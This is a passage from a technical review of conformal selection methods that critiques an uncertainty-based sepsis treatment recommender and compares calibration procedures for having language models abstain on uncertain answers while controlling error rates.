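Shen and colleagues also present a theorem that $\kappa$ is higher on average for patients who died. The two conditions they list do not guarantee this, because two modules with identical outputs can satisfy both and give every patient a $\kappa$ of zero. The proof also assumes that the modules disagree in a region where patients who died are more common, and that they nearly agree on survivors. The claim fits a small case study, in which the average $\kappa$ stayed low in ten survivors, while in ten patients who died it rose as their condition worsened.

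### From the score to a shortlist

For a new patient $j$, the null hypothesis is $\kappa_j \ge c$, where $c$ is now a limit on uncertainty. A patient is good if $\kappa_j < c$. The procedure does not rank patients by $\kappa$ itself but by a prediction of it, $\hat\kappa$, which comes from ridge regression on the embedding. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The p-value is

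$$p_j = \frac{\#\{i : \kappa_i \ge c,\ \hat\kappa_i < \hat\kappa_j\} + U_j\left(1 + \#\{i : \kappa_i \ge c,\ \hat\kappa_i = \hat\kappa_j\}\right)}{n+1},$$

where $i$ runs over the calibration patients. It counts those whose uncertainty was too high even though the regression predicted a lower value for them than for patient $j$. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule then selects the patients who will receive a recommendation. This is cfBH with the clipped score, with low predicted uncertainty in place of a high model score.

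### What the curves show

Shen and colleagues plot realised FDR and power for $c$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, at target levels from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. They report that the FDR stays within the target and eventually levels off, while power rises to 1. When $c$ is higher, the FDR levels off and power reaches 1 at lower target levels.

At $c = 0.1$, power stays close to zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.7. The paper contrasts this with a case in which the FDR is already constant at 0.1 and power is as high as 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. It doesn't give the cut-off for that case, but it is presumably the highest, 0.4, because a higher $c$ leaves fewer patients above it.

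The null share explains both results. The FDR stays at 10% however far $\alpha$ rises, which implies that about 10% of patients have a $\kappa$ of at least $c$. At a target level of 10% or more, the procedure then selects practically everyone, including these patients. In MIMIC-III, about 355 of the 355 patients would receive a recommendation. Shen and colleagues take the rise in power to show that the procedure selects all confident candidates. It does, but at this point it also selects the unconfident ones, so this part of the curves is not evidence that the regression works.

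At $c = 0.1$, the null share must be at least about 70%, since power would otherwise have reached 1 earlier. Moving the cut-off changed the share of "bad" patients from at least about 70% to about 10% for the same patients, model and recommended doses.

The low power at $c = 0.1$ suggests that the regression is weak, but how strongly depends on the null share. If the null share is about 70%, a list at $\alpha = 0.6$ has to be only slightly better than a random draw, and the regression still finds almost no patients for it. If the null share is 90%, the same result is less surprising. A table of the null share at each cut-off would show which case applies. Neither curve measures whether the recommended doses are right, because the doses do not enter the calculation of FDR or power.

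Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted threshold for a meaningful difference between two distributions, and they offer the curves as a practical guide for choosing $c$. Choosing $c$ this way could violate Jin and Candès's requirement that the cut-off not depend on the calibration data. A user who looks for high power at a low target level will also tend to choose a cut-off that almost everyone meets, so the selection removes nobody. It would be better to use training data to measure how often the model's recommendations match the recorded treatments at different values of $\kappa$, and to set $c$ from that.

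### Why predict a score that the model can compute?

The outcome of a candidate in a molecular screen is unknown until the laboratory tests it, whereas $\kappa$ depends only on the patient's record. Both modules use the same embedding, so a hospital that can run the model to get a recommendation can also compute $\kappa$. Shen and colleagues describe computing it during inference and note that it does not require the treatment label.

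The hospital could select every patient with $\kappa < c$. Under this definition of a false discovery, its list would have an FDR of zero and a power of 1 at every target level, and it would need no calibration set. The power at $c = 0.1$ is therefore near zero only because the procedure uses a regression estimate of $\kappa$ instead of the value the hospital can calculate.

Ranking patients by the exact $\kappa$ and then running cfBH would not help either. If 106 of 355 new patients had a $\kappa$ below the cut-off and the target level were 10%, the procedure would select all 106 and then about 12 patients known to be above the cut-off, because it keeps adding patients until errors make up about 10% of the selection.

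The inference would be useful if $\kappa$ were unavailable when the hospital had to decide, for example because the second module was too slow to use at the bedside or because $\kappa$ depended on notes not yet written. A regression on the early measurements could then predict $\kappa$, and the calibration step would account for the prediction errors. In the experiments, however, the regression uses the full embedding, which is also used to compute $\kappa$.

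### Which patients trained the regression

Jin and Candès assume that the training process is independent of the calibration and test samples, but Shen and colleagues write that they trained $\hat\kappa$ "on the calibration and test sets". They may have meant that they applied it to those sets, since elsewhere they require $\hat\kappa$ to be computed the same way for both. If they did train it on those sets, whether the guarantee holds depends on how they trained it.

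| Data used to fit the regression | Does the FDR guarantee hold? |
|---|---|
| Training patients only | Yes, by the cfBH proof |
| Calibration patients and their $\kappa$ | No |
| Calibration and test patients and their $\kappa$, all treated alike | Yes, but this requires the $\kappa$ of every new patient |
| Calibration patients with their $\kappa$, test patients with features only | Not in general |

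Fitting the regression to the calibration patients makes its predictions more accurate for them than for new patients. Calibration patients with a high $\kappa$ get high predictions, while new patients with an equally high $\kappa$ get predictions closer to the average. The new patients look safer by comparison, so their p-values are too small. This could matter in MIMIC-III, where the embedding appears to have 384 numbers, more than there are calibration patients.

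The third row is valid because swapping a test patient with a calibration patient does not change the fitted regression. Huo and colleagues prove FDR control under this kind of symmetry. But a hospital that knows every patient's $\kappa$ does not need the regression. OptCS-Full, by Bai and Jin, restores the symmetry for the case in the last row.

A smaller problem is that Shen and colleagues used the same set for calibration and validation. They chose settings such as the weight of the uncertainty penalty, which affects $\kappa$, based on the validation results. They optimised prediction accuracy and estimated mortality, not the length of the shortlist, so the effect on the FDR is probably small, but a separate validation set would have avoided it.

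### The printed theorem

The theorem states that the FDR is at most $\alpha$ for independent draws from one population. If the regression is fitted on separate data, this bound follows directly from the result of Jin and Candès. But some steps in the printed argument are wrong, and a reader who relies on them could misunderstand the guarantee.

Jin and Candès bound the probability that a candidate is bad and has a small p-value. Equation 9 in *SAFER* replaces "is bad" with "is in the selected set $\mathcal{S}$":

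$$\mathbb{P}(j \in \mathcal{S} \text{ and } p_j \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

If this bound held, each patient would have at most a probability $\alpha$ of being selected, because the Benjamini-Hochberg rule selects only candidates with p-values of at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, at most 10% of patients would then receive a recommendation on average. But the curves show that at one cut-off the procedure selects nearly everyone when $\alpha = 0.1$. The correct bound limits false selections without limiting the number of correct ones.

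The appendix also uses the inequality $P(\text{bad and selected}) \le \alpha\,P(\text{selected})$ for each patient. If every patient were bad, this could hold only if the list were always empty, which the Benjamini-Hochberg rule does not ensure. Even where the inequality holds, summing it over patients bounds the selection-conditioned error rate rather than the FDR.

The printed nonconformity score also mistakenly adds a large constant for bad cases. It should add the constant for good cases, as the clipped score does, to reproduce the p-value above. It should also compare the treatment label with $\kappa$ instead of $c$.

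### Low uncertainty does not mean a correct treatment

The theorem bounds the expected share of selected patients who have $\kappa \ge c$. It therefore does not support the statement by Shen and colleagues that controlling the FDR lets clinicians trust that the expected share of incorrect recommendations is bounded. It also does not support the statement in the lay summary of *SAFER* that the system "helps reduce the chance of harmful decisions".

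If both modules give a probability of 0.9 to the same harmful dose and agree on the rest, $\kappa$ is zero and the patient counts as a correct discovery. The same happens if both spread their probability evenly over all 25 treatments, even though the model then gives no reason to recommend one over another. Conversely, if the main module is right about an unusually sick patient and the survivor module, which was trained on few such patients, is wrong, the patient counts as a false discovery.

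A low $\kappa$ could still be associated with correct treatment in practice. Comparing the model's errors among selected and rejected patients would test this, but the published accuracy results are for all survivors. In MIMIC-III, the recorded treatment was among the model's top three for 85% of them. There is no corresponding figure for survivors with a low $\kappa$.

The evidence on mortality is also indirect. Shen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict death from a patient's features and actual treatment, then ran it with the recommended treatment instead. They report mortality reductions of 0.39 and 0.46 for the two cohorts, defined as differences between mortality rates. Only 12% and 16% of patients died, so differences that large are impossible. The figures must be relative reductions or use some other scale.

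The estimate also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the risk of death. If doctors gave more vasopressors to patients who looked worse in ways the records do not capture, the network could learn that vasopressors cause death. It would then predict fewer deaths whenever the model recommended a lower dose. Shen and colleagues list such hidden factors, missing labels, and coexisting illnesses among the problems they have not solved.

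### What controlling wrong treatments would require

The simplest approach counts a recommendation as wrong if it differs from the recorded treatment. The calibration labels then already exist, so a user could run cfBH with $\kappa$, or any other score, as the ranking. This would control the rate of disagreement with clinicians among the selected recommendations. But by Shen and colleagues' argument, the recorded treatment is an unreliable standard for patients who died. Calibrating on survivors alone would break exchangeability, because nobody knows which new patients will survive. Survival also doesn't prove that another dose would have been worse.

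A stronger definition compares what would happen to the patient under two treatments. Only one of these outcomes occurs, so methods usually target the average difference $\tau(x)$ among patients with the same features $x$. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* tests the null hypothesis that $\tau(x)$ is at most a clinically meaningful threshold. It uses hospital records only to train the model and calibrates on patients from a randomised trial. Selection therefore indicates that patients with the same features benefit on average, but the selected patient may not.

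Randomised trials can also support conclusions about individuals. Jin and Candès describe a search for treated trial participants who did no better than they would have without the treatment. The control group serves as the calibration set, because random assignment makes its outcomes comparable with those the treated group would have had without treatment. They extend this to other ways of assigning treatment in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023). *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (2021) also relies on random assignment and counts a participant with no positive effect as a false discovery. These methods assess treatments that patients have already received, so they can show who benefited but do not by themselves determine the next dose.

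To estimate $\tau(x)$, researchers often replace the missing comparison with a pseudo-outcome. If $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat e$ is the estimated probability of treatment, and $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without it, the pseudo-outcome is

$$\phi = \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 + \frac{T(Y-\hat\mu_1)}{\hat e} - \frac{(1-T)(Y-\hat\mu_0)}{1-\hat e}.$$

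Suppose a drug raises the chance of survival from 70% to 80%, and a coin toss decides who gets it. Even with perfect predictions, $\phi$ is 0.5 for a treated patient who survives and −1.5 for one who dies. It is −0.5 for an untreated patient who survives and 1.5 for one who dies. These values average 0.1, the true effect, but none is close to it.

Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, study how this noise affects selection. Their null hypothesis resembles the one in *SAFER*, but the quantity that must stay below $c$ is the actual error of the predicted effect, $A = |\hat\tau(x) - \tau(x)|$. Nobody can observe $A$, so they start from the squared gap between the prediction and the pseudo-outcome. The average of this squared gap is $A^2$ plus the variance of $\phi$. In the drug example, a prediction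 that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the average, while the variance adds 0.74. They subtract an estimate of the variance, train a model to predict the remaining error from the patient's features, and calibrate that model on separate data. In their experiments, this raised power considerably while controlling the FDR.

Lu and colleagues estimate the variance by regressing the squared gap on the features. This estimate also includes $A^2$, so subtracting all of the estimate can remove the error the method is meant to detect. They allow a partial subtraction, though mainly to guard against errors in the variance estimate. Their FDR guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. It also requires that the records include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and that every kind of patient had a real chance of receiving either treatment. Even when these conditions hold, a small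 error does not mean that the treatment helps, since the model may accurately predict harm.

These requirements are hard to meet with sepsis records. There are 25 treatments instead of two, and doctors would rarely withhold vasopressors from a patient in severe shock, so the records contain little evidence about what would happen without them. The effect of one dose also depends on the doses that follow it. A more practical study could randomly assign patients to the model's recommendations or usual care for a fixed period and define a wrong selection as a patient whose expected outcome is no better with the recommendations than with usual care. It would set aside some patients for calibration and fix the outcome, the required benefit and $\alpha$ before the trial.

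## Accepting language-model answers below an uncertainty cut-off

A language model answers every question it receives, and some of its answers are wrong. An operator who wants to show only reliable answers can compute an uncertainty score for each answer, show those with scores at or below a cut-off, and have the system abstain on the rest. The candidates here are answers, and a false discovery is a wrong answer that the system shows. Unlike the filters placed before the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, the uncertainty score itself ranks the candidates.

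For multiple-choice questions, a common uncertainty score is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, which is low when one option dominates. For free-form answers, the score may be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. It may also be semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across those groups. Like ensemble disagreement, all of these scores can be low for a wrong answer.

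The choice of method depends on when the answers are needed. A hospital that generates 500 reports overnight and reviews the selection in the morning can compare all 500 before choosing, as cfBH does. A chat assistant's answers have to be accepted or rejected one at a time, so the operator usually sets one cut-off from calibration data and applies it to every later question.

### Conformal Alignment for batches

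Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, adapt conformal selection to batches of model outputs. "Alignment" here only means that an output meets a standard the user has chosen. The method needs reference cases for which a trusted answer or report exists:

1. Generate an output for every reference case and score it against the trusted version. An output is good if this alignment score is above a cut-off $c$.
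2. Split the reference cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. On the training set, fit a small model that predicts from uncertainty measures whether an output is good.
4. Apply this predictor to the calibration cases and to the new outputs.
5. Run cfBH with the clipped score and no random tie-breaking, using the predictions as model scores.

The proof for cfBH therefore also applies to this method, and the language model stays unchanged. The predictor can combine many weak signals, such as how similar 20 sampled answers are to each other and the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

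Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, using batches of 500 questions and repeating the experiment 500 times. They counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.3 on a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The FDR stayed within the target for both language models. At a target of 5%, power was about 50% for LLaMA-2-13B-chat and close to zero for the weaker OPT-13B. As the target rose, the FDR levelled off at the share of each model's answers that were wrong, which was below 25% for LLaMA and 50% for OPT.

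For comparison, they also tested showing every answer that the model rated at least $1-\alpha$ likely to be true. This method exceeded the target FDR because the models were overconfident, and it found fewer of the correct answers.

Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred reference cases are enough. Far fewer would not be, because the method would then have to accept a large share of the answers or none. They used 30% of the reference cases for calibration, so 100 cases provide only 30. With a 5% target, any non-empty list must then contain at least 323 of the 500 answers. That minimum falls to 67 with 500 reference cases and to 17 with 2,000.

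In a second test, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. Software converted each report and the radiologist's version into 14 yes-or-no labels, and a report counted as good if at least 12 labels matched. The method again controlled the FDR, but with lower power than for question answering. The guarantee covers only the user's definition of a good report, which here allows two wrong labels. Gui and colleagues also acknowledge that the labelling software can disagree with human evaluation.

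### What an error rate means for a stream

When one cut-off applies to a stream, the usual target is the selection-conditioned error rate (SCER). Let $S$ be 1 if the system shows an answer and 0 if it abstains, and let $F$ be 1 if the answer is wrong. Then

$$\text{SCER} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[F S]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} = \mathbb{P}(F = 1 \mid S = 1).$$

The denominator is the retention, the expected share of answers that the system shows. The numerator and denominator are both averages over new questions and over the calibration sets that could have determined the cut-off.

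Suppose a system is equally likely to have a day when it shows one answer, which is wrong, or a day when it shows 99 answers, all correct. The FDR is the average of the daily error proportions, 100% and 0%, so it is 0.5. The SCER is the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of answers, which is 0.5/50, or 0.01. The SCER can also be higher than the FDR, as in the earlier example of four test runs, where the pooled error rate was 26% and the mean FDP was 10%.

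The FDR is of little use when answers are released one at a time. In a batch of one question, an abstention counts as a false discovery proportion of zero, so the FDR is the probability that the question gets a wrong answer. A system that answers 10% of questions therefore has an FDR of only 5% even if half of its answers are wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also distinguish the chance of releasing an error from the error rate among released answers.

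A third kind of guarantee concerns the cut-off the operator actually uses. Let $R(t)$ be the true error rate among answers with uncertainty of at most $t$, and let $\hat t$ be the cut-off chosen from the calibration data. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, either $R(\hat t) \le \alpha$ or the system abstains from everything. With $\delta = 5\%$, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to a cut-off whose error rate is too high. The guarantee does not limit the error rate in those cases.

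### Linear expectation constraints

The SCER is a ratio, which is awkward to control directly. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, short for linear expectation constraints, multiply both sides of $\text{SCER} \le \alpha$ by the retention. If the retention is positive, the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[F S - \alpha S] \le 0.$$

The left-hand side is called the linear risk. Each wrong answer shown adds $1-\alpha$ to it, each correct answer shown subtracts $\alpha$, and each abstention adds nothing.

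To choose a cut-off, LEC sorts the calibration answers from least to most uncertain and keeps a running total of these amounts. It then takes the largest cut-off at which the total is at most $-1$. If the first $k$ answers include $b$ wrong ones, this condition is the same as

$$\frac{b + 1}{k} \le \alpha.$$

At a target of 20%, LEC could accept five calibration answers if none were wrong, or ten if one was wrong. Qin and colleagues' rule for conformal selection has the same form when they add 1 to the count of bad cases. Wang, Aniri and colleagues stated a theorem that LEC keeps the SCER within $\alpha$ for any sample size if the calibration and new cases are exchangeable.

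The rule also extends to two models. If the first model is too uncertain, the question goes to the second, and if the second is also too uncertain, the system abstains. LEC searches for the pair of cut-offs that accepts the most calibration answers while keeping the total for the whole system at or below $-1$.

### The November 2026 counterexample

The theorem is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with *LEC*, gives an exact counterexample. The uncertainty score is uniform between 0 and 1, and an answer is wrong exactly when its score lies between 0.10 and 0.20 or is at least 0.60. The target is 20%, and there are 25 independent calibration cases.

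Because the score is uniform, the retention at a fixed cut-off equals the cut-off. The table gives the true error rate and linear risk for several cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Error rate among accepted answers | Linear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | −0.020 |
| 0.125 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.060 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 16.7% | −0.020 |
| 0.625 | 20% | 0 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.300 |

The safe cut-offs are those up to 0.125 and those from 0.50 to 0.625. LEC has to infer these ranges from 25 cases. Suppose 4, 1, 12 and 8 of the cases fall into the four bands, in order of uncertainty. The first 18 cases then include two errors, and $(2+1)/18$ is 16.7%, so LEC accepts them. Adding a 19th would raise the figure to 21%. The cut-off is therefore the lowest score in the last band. That score is 0.644 on average, and the true error rate at that cut-off is about 22%.

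Other calibration sets lead to cut-offs that are safer than necessary, or to none at all, so Wang, Ye and colleagues averaged over all 3,276 ways in which 25 cases can fall into four bands, using exact fractions. LEC finds a cut-off for 46% of calibration sets. Its mean retention is 25.97%, its linear risk is 0.002078, and its SCER is 20.80%, above the 20% target. A separate simulation with 500,000 calibration sets gave consistent results.

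The excess is small here, but it can be much larger. Suppose that 40% of answers are wrong and the uncertainty score is pure noise. LEC still finds a cut-off at a 20% target whenever the five least uncertain calibration answers are all correct, which happens about 8% of the time, and for some other calibration sets too. Whether a new answer is correct does not depend on its score or the calibration set, so 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, which makes the SCER twice the target.

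This argument applies to every rule that learns its cut-off from labelled cases alone and sometimes accepts an answer, so no such rule can guarantee the SCER for all models and scores. FDR control is still possible because the FDR counts empty lists as zeros, as in the earlier example with random scores. The high-probability guarantee is also possible, because it allows the cut-off to fail for a share $\delta$ of calibration sets.

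### Why the proof fails, and why low retention makes it worse

LEC's proof draws on conformal risk control, a method for losses that change in only one direction as the cut-off rises. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is such a loss, since raising the cut-off can only increase it. But the linear risk goes down with every correct answer and up with every wrong one, so it can cross zero several times, as in the table. A rule that picks the largest acceptable cut-off may then pick one above an unsafe range because of one or two lucky cases.

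The proof also treats the new answer as one more calibration case. But the two are no longer comparable once LEC has chosen the cut-off, because it chose one below which the calibration cases had few enough errors, without using the new answer.

One might accept a small error in the linear risk, but it has to be converted back into an error rate. If the linear risk is at most $\beta$ and the retention is $r$, dividing by $r$ gives

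$$\text{SCER} \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{r}.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, a system that answers 80% of questions can exceed its target by 1.25 percentage points, while one that answers 5% can exceed it by 20 points. In the counterexample, the excess is 0.002078 / 0.2597, or 0.8 points.

### The stability-compensated repair

Wang, Ye and colleagues compare LEC's cut-off with the one the same rule would choose if it also knew whether the new answer was right. They split the linear risk into two parts:

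$$\text{linear risk} = -\,\text{reserve} + \text{instability}.$$

The reserve is how far the linear risk would be below zero with the full data. The instability is how much the linear risk rises, on average, when the rule chooses without one of the cases. In the counterexample, the reserve of 0.0227 is too small to cover the instability of 0.0248. The paper's method, SC-LEC, limits the search so that the reserve is always large enough.

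It starts from an anchor, a cautious cut-off that is known to be safe with room to spare. The margin $\eta$ measures this room and equals the anchor's retention times the gap between $\alpha$ and its error rate. An anchor that shows 60% of answers with an error rate of 5% has a margin of $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$ at a target of 20%. In practice the margin is unknown, so the more powerful version of the method, SC-D, estimates it from separate data:

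1. Use the uncertainty scores of one group of cases to propose up to 20 possible anchors.
2. On a second group, with known outcomes, compute an upper confidence bound on the linear risk of each anchor. The bounds hold for all anchors together with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Choose an anchor whose bound is below zero and use the distance from zero as $\eta$. The main experiments took the anchor with the largest margin. If no bound is below zero, abstain from everything.
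4. Compute how many calibration cases $h$ beyond the anchor the search may cover.
5. On a third group of $n$ cases, check the anchor and the next $h$ scores, and take the largest cut-off at which the running total is at most zero. If there is none, abstain.

The condition in the fourth step is

$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is an upper bound on the chance that the anchor itself looks unsafe in the third group. By symmetry, a new answer has a probability of at most $h/(n+1)$ of landing in the extra range. Even if every answer there is wrong, the range adds at most $(1-\alpha)h/(n+1)$ to the linear risk, and the anchor's margin covers that amount. In one run with 2,738 calibration cases, a margin of 0.0806 and a target of 20%, the search could cover 275 cases beyond the anchor.

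A second version, SC-S, applies the general argument about reserve and instability. It is more cautious than SC-D. When both use the same anchor and the same target of at most a third, SC-D accepts every answer that SC-S accepts.

If the margin is valid, the SCER is at most $\alpha$. SC-LEC estimates the margin from data, so this bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the first two groups of data, and the SCER is still an average over the third. Including the cases where the estimated margin is invalid in the average can raise the bound by as much as $(1-\alpha)\delta$ divided by the retention. At $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this increase is 5 percentage points at 80% retention and 40 points at 10%. The repair does not automatically extend to two-model routing, which would need its own bound on the instability.

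### Confidence bounds on each cut-off

A more direct approach tests the cut-offs one by one. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) describes this method for language models under the name CIC. The user fixes a grid of $K$ cut-offs in advance. For each one, CIC counts the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate that fails with probability at most $\delta/K$. It chooses the largest cut-off whose bound is at most $\alpha$. All $K$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the guarantee holds whichever cut-off CIC chooses.

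The type of bound matters most at strict targets. With 20 cut-offs, $\delta = 5\%$ and a target of 5%, the exact Clopper-Pearson bound needs at least 117 accepted answers with no errors, while the simpler Hoeffding bound needs 1,199. On TriviaQA with the model Qwen2.5-7B, CIC with the Hoeffding bound found no cut-off at the 5% target in any of 100 random splits. With Clopper-Pearson, it failed in four splits and showed 39% of answers on average. At a 10% target, it showed 74% of answers with Hoeffding and 83% with Clopper-Pearson.

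The algorithm that Dong and Shinnou ran differs from the one they proved valid. The version they ran tries every calibration score as a cut-off and uses $\delta$ instead of $\delta/K$ for each. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tests cut-offs in a set order and allows the full $\delta$ each time, provided that testing stops at the first failure. The printed algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the largest cut-off that passes, so every additional cut-off is another chance to pass by luck. The average realised error rates were nevertheless below the target in nearly all settings, but they exclude splits in which CIC found no cut-off. For Vicuna-13B at a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, CIC found no cut-off in 86 of 100 splits, and the other 14 had a mean error rate of 5.5%.

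### Retention and error on three benchmarks

Wang, Ye and colleagues compared these approaches on CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TriviaQA, using four Qwen models, five target levels and 100 random splits. They included Learn then Test, a general method. Their version of it amounts to CIC with a grid of 20 cut-offs and the Clopper-Pearson bound at $\delta/K$. The table lists retention, then error rate, for Qwen2.5-32B. The error rate is the total number of accepted errors divided by the total number of accepted answers over the 100 splits. The percentage after each dataset's name is the error rate if the system shows every answer.

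| Dataset | Target | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-S | SC-D | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (16%) | 10% | 84.6%, 9.9% | 55.4%, 3.2% | 51.3%, 3.3% | 58.0%, 3.6% | 79.3%, 8.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (16%) | 20% | 100%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 74.5%, 7.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% | 99.9%, 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (5%) | 5% | 99.6%, 4.5% | 77.5%, 0.8% | no answers | 78.9%, 0.9% | 94.8%, 2.8% |
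| ARC-Challenge (5%) | 20% | 99.9%, 4.7% | 93.3%, 2.6% | 99.8%, 4.7% | 99.9%, 4.7% | 99.6%, 4.6% |
| TriviaQA (39%) | 10% | 38.7%, 10.2% | no answers | no answers | no answers | 29.2%, 7.6% |
| TriviaQA (39%) | 20% | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | no answers | 39.0%, 10.4% | 57.7%, 16.9% |

At a 20% target, the model could show every answer on the first two datasets and still meet the target, yet SC-D withheld more than a fifth of the answers on CommonsenseQA. Much of this withholding comes from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. Choosing the largest anchor that passed instead raised SC-D's retention to nearly 100% on CommonsenseQA and 53% on TriviaQA.

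The extra answers that SC-D accepts beyond the anchor are wrong more often than the rest. On CommonsenseQA at the 20% target, 23% of them were wrong, but the anchor's low error rate kept the overall error rate at 7.8%. The score separated right from wrong answers about as well on TriviaQA, but the median margin was only 0.016, compared with 0.082 on CommonsenseQA. The search could therefore cover only 45 calibration cases beyond the anchor on TriviaQA, compared with 279 on CommonsenseQA.

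LEC's error rate exceeded its target in 21 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, 13 of them on TriviaQA. Most excesses were slight and could be noise. The largest was for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA at a 5% target, where LEC showed only 2.6% of answers and 7.3% of those shown were wrong. The $\beta/r$ formula predicts an excess when retention is this low.

Learn then Test had higher retention than SC-D in 51 of the 60 combinations and lower retention in six, all on ARC-Challenge. In the other three, neither method showed any answers. The counts were the same when Learn then Test used only the final calibration cases, which are less than half of the labelled data SC-D used. Learn then Test also gives a guarantee for the cut-off actually in use, so these results offer little practical reason to prefer SC-D.

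A better uncertainty score can raise retention and reduce errors at the same time. Terven and colleagues trained an add-on to Qwen3-14B to judge whether an answer is correct, using 8,000 of the model's own answers labelled right or wrong. On TriviaQA, the add-on gave 30.9% retention and a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for the model's calibrated confidence in its own answers. Terven and colleagues released answers whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a set value, which gives no finite-sample guarantee. Under a scoring rule that penalises errors, the system did worse on a second dataset, NQ-Open, than a system that never answers.

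### Separate cut-offs for groups of questions

An average error rate of 10% may combine 4% on easy questions with 25% on hard ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, July 2026) calibrates a separate cut-off for each group in a hierarchy, for example all questions, then each subject, then each difficulty level within a subject. The Clopper-Pearson bound for each cut-off must be at most $\alpha$, with $\delta$ divided by the number of groups. The system tries the most specific group first. If the answer is too uncertain for that group's cut-off, or the group has no cut-off, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains if the answer meets no group's cut-off.

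A broad group therefore receives only the answers that its subgroups have passed on, which tend to be harder. Salem and colleagues calibrate each cut-off on answers passed on in the same way. Their proof requires separate calibration data for each level of the hierarchy, but their default version reuses the same data. They measured the added error at below 1% on average but as high as 34% in the worst case on the small ARC dataset.

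When the mix of groups changed between calibration and testing, a single cut-off exceeded the risk limit in up to 47% of trials. With a separate cut-off for each group, Salem and colleagues found no violations in 500 trials on ARC-Challenge for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. However, the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the system either answered nothing or, with Llama, still had some excess error in its worst group.

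The proven limit applies to the answers that each cut-off accepts, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit for each group as a whole. Leftover answers from several subjects share the broader cut-off, so their average error can be acceptable even when most of those from one subject are wrong. An operator who needs a firm limit for every group should not let answers fall back to a broader cut-off.

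### Which guarantee to choose

FDR control suits batches that people use as a unit, such as a night's X-ray reports or a set of machine-written labels for a training dataset. It gives each batch equal weight, however many outputs the batch contains. Online versions of conformal selection extend FDR control to candidates that arrive one at a time.

For an assistant that runs for months with one cut-off, the high-probability guarantee is usually the best choice, because the operator has only one calibration set. Learn then Test provides this guarantee with a single labelled dataset, as does CIC with a grid fixed in advance and $\delta/K$ for each cut-off. A short grid helps, because each additional cut-off makes all the bounds stricter.

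The SCER suits an organisation that calibrates many times and cares about total errors, such as a company that sets a separate cut-off for each of several hundred customers and pays for every wrong answer. The organisation needs an anchor with a verified margin. It should also check the retention before relying on the target, because a system that answers few questions has little room for a mistake in the margin.

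## When new candidates differ from the calibration data

Exchangeability often fails because someone chose which cases to label. Laboratories test the molecules that chemists find promising, and a college has graduation outcomes only for the students it admitted. Randomly splitting the labeled data into a calibration set and mock candidates cannot reveal the problem, because both come from the same selected cases.

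### Labelled cases that someone chose

Suppose a model predicts well for one chemical family, A, and badly for another, B. The calibration set has 900 molecules from A and 100 from B. A certain score cut-off selects 80 calibration molecules from A, 4 of them bad, and 20 from B, 6 of them bad. If a new pool had the same mix, about 10% of the molecules selected from it would be false discoveries.

The next library has 1,000 candidates, half of them from B. If nothing else has changed, about 44 candidates from A and 100 from B score above the cut-off. About 32 of these 144 (22%) are bad. cfBH would estimate the FDP at $1000 \times 11/(1001 \times 144)$, or 7.6%. At a target of 10%, it might therefore lower the cut-off further.

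Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of features changes but candidates with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome as before. A user can often detect this shift without new labels by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from candidates. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the two groups differ.

In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès correct for the shift by weighting the calibration cases. The weight $w(x)$ is how common the features $x$ are among candidates, divided by how common they are among calibration cases. Without random tie-breaking, the weighted p-value is

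$$p_j = \frac{w(X_j) + \sum_{i:\,V_i < \hat V_j} w(X_i)}{w(X_j) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)}.$$

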